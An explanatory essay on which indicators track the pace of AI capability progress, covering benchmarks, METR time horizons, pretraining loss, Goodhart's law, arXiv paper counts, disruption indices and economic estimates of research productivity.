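# Which Indicators Track the Pace of AI Capability Progress

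## What would an indicator have to do to track AI capability?

Indicators of AI progress are measurements people use to judge how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. The usual ones are the number of research papers, money invested, the computing power used in training, training loss (a model's average error in predicting text), test scores, and performance on paid work. Forecasters extrapolate from them, companies advertise them, and regulators base rules on them. They often conflict, and some can rise while capability stays the same.

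Capability here means what an AI system can do when used competently, which may be far from what people do with it day to day. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, in a passage reproduced on the website Ftrain. METR's figure is based on how long a human would need rather than how long the model runs, and in real use people interrupt the model and it stops to ask for feedback.

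### How developers make a model

Most of the indicators concern large language models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set those weights in stages. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce, describes these stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining loss is the model's average remaining error on text it has not seen, and lower is better. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, and gets a reward for good answers. Developers also make other refinements at this stage,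 such as further training on chosen examples.

A model's performance still isn't fixed after training. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and writing out more steps often gives better answers. The computing power this takes is called inference compute. The same trained model can therefore do more or less, depending on how much inference compute its user is willing to pay for.

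A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model, and the largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2025. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed rather than an amount. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given date, including unreleased ones.

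### From money to economic effect

Money buys chips and pays researchers, who produce models. People score the models on tests and use them for work, and that use eventually changes economic output and wages. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes much the same chain, in which resources lead to behaviour, which then leads to outcomes through people and institutions. Each indicator measures a particular stage of this chain.

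| Link | Indicators | What must happen before the next link moves |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Investment, company spending | Firms build data centres, buy chips and hire |
| Chips and researchers | Training compute, headcount, research papers | Researchers run experiments and pretrain a model |
| Pretrained model | Pretraining loss | Developers apply reinforcement learning |
| Finished model | Benchmark scores, length of tasks completed | The developer releases it and others build it into products |
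| Work | Success on paid jobs, field experiments | Firms reorganise and regulators give approval |
| Economy | Productivity, employment, revenue | |

Input indicators measure the money, chips and researchers that go into building AI models, while output indicators measure what the resulting models can do. Pretraining loss falls between the two because it measures a model that is still unfinished.

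Each link is imperfect. Bengio and colleagues note that research and development takes most of the computing budget at AI companies, so doubling that budget doesn't necessarily double the size of the next training run. Better algorithms, on the other hand, get more capability out of the same chips. "Effective compute" is an attempt to count computing power and better algorithms together.

Each link also takes time. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects it to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Delays further down the chain are longer and much less regular. Bengio and colleagues report that coding assistants spread widely among programmers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings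 often need three to five more years for approval, integration and training. Because the lag differs so much from field to field, nobody can work out today's capability by shifting an economic series back by a fixed number of years. The chain also feeds back into itself, because AI models now do part of the research that produces their successors.

### Level, slope and acceleration

People arguing about AI progress can easily confuse three separate questions: how capable AI is, how fast it is improving, and whether the improvement is speeding up. If C(t) is capability at time t, the first is about the level, C(t), the second about the slope, dC/dt, and the third about the acceleration, d²C/dt².

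AI capability can be at a low level and still be rising quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the example of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, though the tasks remained far shorter than the work professionals routinely sustain. The paper calls this "behind and closing". Conversely, a test on which every leading model scores 98% shows that capability is high, at least on those tasks, but can't show how fast it is improving because the scores have little room to rise.

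Acceleration is the hardest of the three to establish because it is a difference between differences. Suppose an index reads 120, 130 and 145 in three successive years. The yearly gain rises from 10 to 15, an apparent speed-up of 50%. But if the true value in the middle year was 133, the gains were 13 and 12, and there was no speed-up. Three-point errors are common. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the model Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

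Epoch AI nonetheless found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change falling in April 2024. METR's time horizon also sped up that year, but by 40%, and in October. A later estimate also leaves the size of the acceleration uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR judged capabilities to be advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

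### Capability has no natural unit

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that benchmarks, unlike rulers, measure abstract qualities that have no definite metric. A percentage score is only the share of one particular set of questions that a model got right, not a unit of capability in the way that a metre is a unit of length.

Take one model that goes from 50% to 55% and another that goes from 90% to 95%. Each gained five points. The first cut its errors by a tenth, from 50 in a hundred to 45, while the second halved them, from 10 to 5. In odds (successes per failure) the first moved from 1 to about 1.2 and the second from 9 to 19. Which description is right depends on what the model is for. If a person checks every answer, five points is five points. If the model must get twenty steps in a row right, and each step succeeds or fails independently, then going from 90% to 95% per step lifts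 its chance of finishing from 12% to 36%, whereas at 55% per step it will practically never finish. (Error rates mislead in their own way near the top of a test, where some of the remaining "errors" may be faulty questions.)

The choice of scale changes conclusions. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, a one-point difference between systems on MMLU corresponded to a difference of about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. When Costa converted both scores to the logarithm of the odds, the ratio was 0.98, so the differences were nearly the same size on both tests. Six systems are too few to establish which scale is better.

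Claims of acceleration depend most on the choice of scale. If the length of the tasks a model can finish grows from one hour to two, then four, then eight at equal intervals, progress is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings. Any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order leaves unchanged which model is better, but it can turn a speed-up into steady progress or even a slowdown. A claim that AI progress has accelerated is therefore incomplete without a stated scale.

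### Six tests for an indicator

A perfect indicator of AI capability would meet six requirements, and no indicator in use meets them all. It would measure capability itself rather than something related to it, and its readings would be comparable from year to year. It would have headroom, meaning room for better models to score higher. It would be timely and observable by outsiders, and it would keep tracking capability after people began to target it.

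The hardest requirement for input indicators to meet is that they measure capability at all, since a large training run can produce a poor model. Pretraining loss comes closer, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

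Benchmarks may not measure the specific abilities they are labelled with. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests measured different things, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test would. Often they didn't. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Desai and colleagues allow that one general ability may explain the overlap between reasoning and knowledge, which would help anyone tracking general capability. But the overlap is a problem for anyone relying on a test's label to tell whether reasoning in particular has improved.

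An indicator's scores stop being comparable over time whenever the underlying test changes. METR revised its set of tasks between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time horizon, and Costa compared the seven systems with results on both. A doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so an analyst who joined the two series could mistake part of the revision's effect for faster progress. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are also consistent with a doubling on the old version being almost exactly a doubling on the new. Rerunning more old models whenever a test changes would make such estimates more precise.

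Tests often have to be replaced because they saturate, meaning that models score so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, so they built a common scale to link old and new ones. To exclude saturated benchmarks, Desai and colleagues dropped any on which the gap between the best and the median model was under 5% on a normalised scale, which removed four of the 56. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the loss of usable benchmarks is structural, since progress itself saturates them and new ones require scarce expert judgment. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that this matters for safety because companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk lies below some bound,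 and a test that the model has maxed out cannot establish one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Indicators that fail on timeliness tend to fail on visibility too, because companies have the newest models before anyone else can test them. Public data are sparse even after release. Costa's sample of 62 systems includes 27 closed ones, meaning the developer keeps the weights private. Of those 27, 19 had no estimate of training compute, including every closed release from 2026. Only seven systems in the whole sample had both a compute estimate and a time horizon at 50% success, and both are needed to check how the two measures are related.

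Access to a developer's internal evidence helps evaluators, but readers may still be unable to check the results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw such evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but can't retrace them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three figures regularly: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where the computing power goes. The company also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures, since the public would otherwise have to trust the developer's own reporting.

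### Goodhart's law

The last of the six tests goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The usual version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

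*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished, and all four have counterparts in AI testing. In the regressional form, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the model that tops a leaderboard probably owes part of its lead to luck. In the extremal form, a relation that held over the normal range breaks when someone pushes the measure far outside it, as when a developer trains a model so hard on exam questions that exam skill stops predicting useful skill. In the causal form, an action such as training on leaked test questions raises the measure without affecting the goal. The adversarial form is deliberate gaming of the measure.

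*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error. If G and ξ are independent and both follow bell curves, the expected value of G still rises with M. With equal variances, half of any lead over the mean is real on average, so picking the top scorer is still sensible. But if huge errors are more common than huge values of G, the expected value of G falls as M rises among the very highest scores. A leaked answer key produces this kind of rare, very large error.

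Developers can protect a benchmark by keeping its questions secret, though this makes it harder for outsiders to check what it contains. Developers may also have reason to understate a model's capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A company near such a limit would want its loss to look worse. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that changes in training could worsen the figure at almost no cost and without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, a use in which nobody gains by distorting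 it.

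## Do more papers mean faster progress?

Research papers are easy to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, found about 102,000 English-language AI papers for 2013 and about 258,000 for 2024. The count grew only 6.3% in the last of those years.

More recent figures come from arXiv, an online repository where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post papers, usually before peer review. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Monthly submissions therefore grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the next two. 闻乐 (2026) reports in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than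 sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

The surge in papers roughly coincides with the faster rise that Epoch AI found in its capability index from April 2024. The two are probably connected, but much of the connection is that better models make papers easier to write. A jump in papers may therefore show only that many researchers have started using last year's models, which is of little help to a forecaster.

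### What happened when arXiv capped submissions

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month, across all subjects. Boboris calls the rule a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out how many papers an author using AI can reasonably produce. Volunteers check submissions, and September's alone generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026) reports in 404 Media that arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", several papers split from one study, and dense AI-written text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many of the low-quality papers.

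Submissions rose despite the cap, to a record 42,152 in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). That is 4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, since October is a day longer. One month is too little to tell what the total would have been without the cap. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to take turns submitting.

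The number of submissions also differs from the number of papers arXiv accepts. CERN Courier reports that rejection rates have climbed, and that the number of submissions held for review has climbed faster. arXiv keeps changing its submission rules. Gault notes that arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025, and that since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing one. A count of accepted papers therefore has breaks where the rules changed, much as METR's time horizon does where its tasks changed.

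### How much AI adds to each author's output

The best-known estimate comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues' *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025). They studied 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). To detect AI-assisted writing, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They dated each author's adoption of AI to the first paper whose abstract the detector flagged, then compared the author's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

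Adoption went with 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The increase reached 89.3% on bioRxiv for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, which fits the idea that much of the help was with writing in English. (These figures are not for AI research itself. Kusumegi and colleagues left out the core AI fields, so that the boom in that subject would not distort the result.)

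Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in how the study dated adoption. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance of at least one flag in a month with n papers is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which rises with n. The month of first detection is therefore likely to be a busy one. The month before it has no flagged papers, so it is likely to be quiet, yet the study uses it as the baseline for all later months.

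Suppose an author consistently averages two papers a month, and a detector flags a fifth of all papers at random. If the monthly numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the author averages 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6 papers in the month before the first detection and 2 in later months. Output appears to rise by 25%, even though the author's average rate hasn't changed.

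Renault and colleagues then tried this on real arXiv data. Their replication of the study gave an average rise of 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, or about 43%. When they replaced the detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find", the rise was 0.37. Flagging at random gave 0.30.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledged the flaw but argued that it explained only part of the rise. They compared their detector with flagging papers at random at the same rate, and also tried methods that don't depend on the quiet month. Where the table gives two figures, the second comes from a stricter threshold for calling a paper AI-assisted.

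| Comparison | Rise in output associated with AI use |
|---|---|
| Original study, arXiv | 36% |
| Detector compared with random flags at the same rate | 13% or 20% |
| Authors who adopted AI in 2023: first half of 2024 against first half of 2022 | 17% or 25% |
| Adopters against matched authors, including some who adopted later | 7% |

The last figure is deliberately conservative, because the later adopters' own gains shrink the difference. The before-and-after figures may include some general growth in publishing. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI use, and Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI use caused the rise, since researchers who adopt AI may differ from those who don't. But the same methods found no rise in data from before ChatGPT, which is good evidence that some of the association is real, although the original 36% now looks too high.

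Even a 36% increase in papers per author would be much smaller than the near-doubling of arXiv submissions since 2024. The data end in June 2024, before models that reason at length became available, so the effect may have grown since. More people may also be submitting, and the small group of very prolific authors that Dietterich describes could add many papers to the total without changing the average author's output much.

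It has also become harder to identify good papers by their writing style. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

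A single AI system can now produce enough papers to noticeably raise publication totals. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. The batch equals 1.7% of the submissions arXiv received that month, and one person would need thirty years to submit it under arXiv's cap.

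The mathematics in those manuscripts is strong evidence of capability, but their number, 722, is not. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. If OpenAI had chosen 400 similar problems, the same model would presumably have produced about 70 manuscripts. The total also depends on how many papers OpenAI chose to make from each result.

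### The work that labs don't publish

Paper counts miss much of what happens at the frontier. Companies wrote 11.5% of the 2024 AI papers with known author affiliations, and universities wrote 68.1%. Yet Stanford HAI credits companies with 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 and universities with one. Epoch AI compiles the list by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, were historically significant or drew many citations. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose model size, amount of training data or training time for several of the most expensive models.

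If a lab finds a better training method and keeps it secret, its next model improves but the number of published papers stays the same. That number rises when a university group later rediscovers the method and publishes it, which doesn't change capability at the frontier.

Countries' shares of AI papers would be a poor guide to where the most capable models come from. China produced 17.8% of AI papers in 2024 and the United States 7.3%, slightly less than India, but in 2025 the United States produced 50 notable models and China 30. The paper shares are rough because the database has no country for 39% of papers.

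Counting models instead of papers doesn't reliably track progress either. The number of notable models fell from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, while capability rose quickly on both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon.

### Weighing papers by importance

If a few papers matter far more than the rest, perhaps analysts should weight the count. One well-known attempt is the CD index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed in 2017 to measure whether a work disrupts earlier research or consolidates it. The idea is that when a discovery makes older work obsolete, later authors cite the discovery and stop citing what came before it. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) gives the formula as

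CD = (N<sub>F</sub> − N<sub>C</sub>) / (N<sub>F</sub> + N<sub>P</sub> + N<sub>C</sub>)

Here N<sub>F</sub> is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, N<sub>C</sub> the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N<sub>P</sub> the number that cite only its references. The index ranges from −1 (fully consolidating) to 1 (fully disruptive). For example, if five later works cite only the paper, two cite it along with its references, and three cite only its references, the index is (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3.

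Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) applied a disruption index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. Their 2021 preprint, *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, reports that the average score of papers five years after publication fell between 1945 and 2010, from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers, however, stayed nearly constant. On this evidence, the growth in publishing added many papers but hardly any extra breakthroughs, a pattern related to the falling productivity of research.

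The decline is in dispute, partly because of papers with no recorded references. Such a paper has no references for others to cite, so N<sub>C</sub> and N<sub>P</sub> are both zero, and a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Often the references exist but the database lacks them. *Dimensions* (2023) found 13 million publications in one database with no references because metadata or full text was missing. If older records have more such gaps, older papers will look more disruptive than they were. Holst and colleagues, in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), found that 98% of papers with a score of exactly 1, measured over ten years, listed no references. When they excluded scores of 1, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

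Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argue that reference lists have grown longer over the decades and pulled the index towards zero. A paper with more references has more predecessors for others to cite, which raises N<sub>P</sub>. In the example above, raising N<sub>P</sub> from 3 to 23 cuts the score from 0.3 to 0.1, even though nobody cites the paper itself any differently. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) describes a variant that leaves N<sub>P</sub> out of the denominator, which would give 3/7, or 0.43, in both cases.

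Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They shuffled citations at random, keeping the number each paper made and received, and found that real papers scored lower than shuffled ones, by a margin that widened over time. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), they answered the point about missing references with a regression that adjusts for works citing nothing. Its estimates for many years from the 1960s on remain below the starting level. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, adds that Holst and colleagues' own corrected models still show a statistically significant decline.

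I think these objections cast more doubt on the size of the decline than on its existence. The unadjusted averages fell fastest in the early decades, and missing references could account for much of that drop. In the adjusted regression, a paper with no references scores 0.69 higher than it otherwise would, and the average for 1969 is only 0.013 below the starting level.

A referee for the *Nature* paper doubted, in the published *Peer Review File*, whether scores from different decades are comparable. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) avoids this problem by excluding papers without references and ranking the others only against papers from the same year. This is a sensible way to find the disruptive papers of 2015, but it can't show whether 2015 was a better year than 2005, because every year's average rank is then the same.

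Disruption scores have more basic problems as a way to track AI. They use a five-year citation window, so nobody can score a 2026 paper until 2031, and work that a lab keeps secret never gets a score. Disruption is also not the same as importance. Two papers presented Nobel-winning work, but James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, while Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22 because it built on established theorems. A paper showing that a familiar training method works far better at a larger scale would probably score low too, even if it greatly improved the next generation of models.

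### What paper counts can still show

Paper counts are more useful for showing what researchers are working on. Stanford HAI's topic classifier identified about 5,000 papers on robotics in 2024 and about 34,000 on generative AI, which had grown sharply. AI is also spreading into other sciences. The United Nations University, citing the AI Index, reports that AI-related papers in the natural sciences rose 26% in 2025.

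A subject's share of all papers is a better indicator of progress than its number of papers, since a tool that helped everyone write 20% more would not change the shares. But use of such tools varies by subject. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that by September 2024 language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers, but no more than 9% in mathematics. Computer science's share could therefore rise simply because its researchers adopted the tools sooner.

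Conference attendance is a useful cross-check on paper counts, because attending costs more than generating another manuscript. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference that Stanford HAI tracks, drew about 26,400 people in 2025, and ICLR drew about 11,000. Both figures include online attendees, whom organisers find hard to count.

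## Are ideas getting harder to find, and is that true of AI?

Economists have a more direct way to judge research than counting papers. They compare how fast a technology improves with how much effort goes into improving it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues did this for computer chips, crops, medicine and the whole US economy, starting from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

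The identity holds by definition, since research productivity means the growth rate divided by the effort. The data can show whether research productivity has changed, and Bloom and colleagues found that it had fallen sharply nearly everywhere they looked.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in physical terms where possible, such as transistors per chip or harvest per acre. For the whole economy, it uses total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and capital don't explain. It usually measures research effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives an "effective number of researchers". If that wage is $200,000, a lab that spends $10 million counts as 50 researchers, whether the money goes to salaries or equipment.

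Chips are the clearest case of ideas getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, a growth rate of 35% a year, compounded continuously. Keeping that up took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell 18-fold over that period. That is a decline of about 7% a year, or a halving roughly every ten years.

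Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine article critical of the paper's conclusion, gives the figures for crops and the economy.

| Field | Growth | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | Steady, 35% a year | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| US crop yields, 1969–2009 | Steady, about 1.5% a year | Up 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop | Down by a broadly similar factor |
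| US economy since the 1930s | Slower than before | Up 20-fold | Down more than 20-fold |

Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress by the number of newly approved drugs and by the years of life saved as death rates from cancer and heart disease fell. Drug research became about five times less productive between 1970 and 2015. The productivity of cancer research fell slightly if one measures research effort by all publications, but steeply if one counts only clinical trials.

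### Why steady progress needs growing effort

The model behind these results is a single equation, often called an idea production function:

A′/A = θ · S<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>−β</sup>

A is the level of the technology, such as chip density, and A′ is its increase per year, so A′/A is the growth rate. S is research effort, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ determines how much the growth rate rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises it by only 41%, because teams duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. If β is 0, ideas don't get harder to find, and if β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

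Dividing both sides by S gives research productivity, θ · S<sup>λ−1</sup> · A<sup>−β</sup>. Productivity can therefore fall because ideas get harder to find (β above 0) or because research gets crowded (λ below 1), and the equation alone can't separate the two causes.

For growth to stay constant, the rise in S<sup>λ</sup> must exactly offset the fall in A<sup>−β</sup>. That happens when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

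The ratio λ/β is the return to research effort, which many papers call r. For chips it is about 35 ÷ 6.7, or 5.2, so each 1% increase in effort was accompanied by about a 5% increase in density.

If chip makers had held their effort at the 1971 level, the growth rate after t years would have been g₀/(1 + βg₀t) under the equation with λ = 1, where g₀ is the starting rate. By 2014, density would have been growing at 9% a year instead of 35%, and it would have risen about a thousandfold since 1971 instead of three-millionfold. Progress would have slowed greatly but not stopped. An essay posted to a forum on progress as *Draft for comment* argues that readers from outside economics have misread the paper on this point, since harder ideas do not by themselves imply stagnation.

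A milder case matters more for anyone using inputs as an indicator. If effort had grown at half its actual rate, it would still have quadrupled by 2014, and research spending would have reached a new high every year, but density growth would have gradually fallen towards 17% a year. Progress can therefore speed up, hold steady or slow down while inputs rise, and an analyst needs to know r and the growth rate of effort to tell which to expect.

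### What the critics dispute

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on an early version of the paper, questions whether a constant percentage gain should be the benchmark for whether ideas are getting "harder" to find. In absolute terms, the average chip researcher of 2014 added more than 150,000 times as many transistors per chip as the average researcher of 1971. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, found considerable agreement about what the data show despite intense debate, but added that the result depends on measuring progress in a particular way. Percentages are a natural choice for chips because buyers have long paid for doublings. AI capability has no natural unit, so research productivity in AI could fall on one scale and hold steady on another.

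Research effort is also hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages, which counts spending on equipment as if it were spending on more staff. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) instead estimated labour and equipment as separate inputs to US patent applications from 1968 to 2019. They found that the productivity of research labour rose by about 1% a year, and concluded that research was short of equipment rather than ideas. Estimates of research effort also depend on which companies are included. Bloom and colleagues tried several selections of chip firms, including Intel alone, and their headline estimate is near the middle of the results.

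Economy-wide research productivity could also fall because researchers keep moving to new kinds of product. If the number of product lines grows as fast as the number of researchers, effort per line stays flat, and research within each line could be as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied narrow fields such as corn and chips, where effort per line had clearly risen. But narrow fields with decades of consistent data tend to be mature, so studying them could miss the new lines where research is most productive. To address this, they also looked at whole firms, whose sales include new products, and found that research productivity fell there too. This meets much of the objection, though the firm data leave out entirely new industries that grew up outside the sample.

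The most serious challenge is Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2025. They followed the patenting of all US firms over 45 years and counted patents directly instead of inferring ideas from growth. Patents per unit of R&D rose. According to Asterisk, the average firm's ratio of patents to R&D spending has gone up by 50% since 1977, although it varies too much for anyone to be sure that it really increased. Breakthrough patents per R&D dollar tripled. (A breakthrough here is a patent whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, so like the CD index it infers importance from what came afterwards.)

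Fort and colleagues also found that patents are still associated with growth in a firm's labour productivity about as strongly as before, but the growth that firms achieve apart from their patents has declined. Asterisk attributes this to markets, citing evidence that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, argues that adding millions of AI researchers is just what the economy needs if low gains per researcher are holding it back, but may help much less if the obstacle lies elsewhere.

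Both sides can be right, because a patent need not improve a technology by a fixed percentage. Suppose each patent adds one unit to a technology. Ten patents raise it by 10% when its level is 100, but by only 1% when its level is 1,000. Patents per dollar haven't changed, but research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it has fallen tenfold. The market explanation fits the whole economy better than it fits chips, because chip makers shipped denser chips on schedule but needed 18 times the effort to do it. AI capability resembles chip density more than GDP, because a developer can measure it before anyone buys the product.

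### Estimates for AI

In AI research, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability. Much of the interest is in whether r is above or below 1. To see why, suppose AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so S would grow in proportion to A. The equation then becomes A′/A = θ · A<sup>λ−β</sup>, where θ absorbs the constants. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though the AI workforce keeps growing.

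*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for five kinds of software. It gives a single best estimate for chess and a range with 90% probability for each of the other four.

| Software | Return to research effort (r) |
|---|---|
| Computer chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of practice needed | 0.5 to 3.7 |
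| SAT solvers, which search for solutions to logical constraints | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. Chess has the best data, and its estimate is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, notes that frequent measurements of software research are rare. Erdil and co-authors are also sceptical about economy-wide figures like those Bloom and colleagues use. In such figures, Erdil and co-authors found remarkably weak statistical evidence that measured research effort affects productivity at all.

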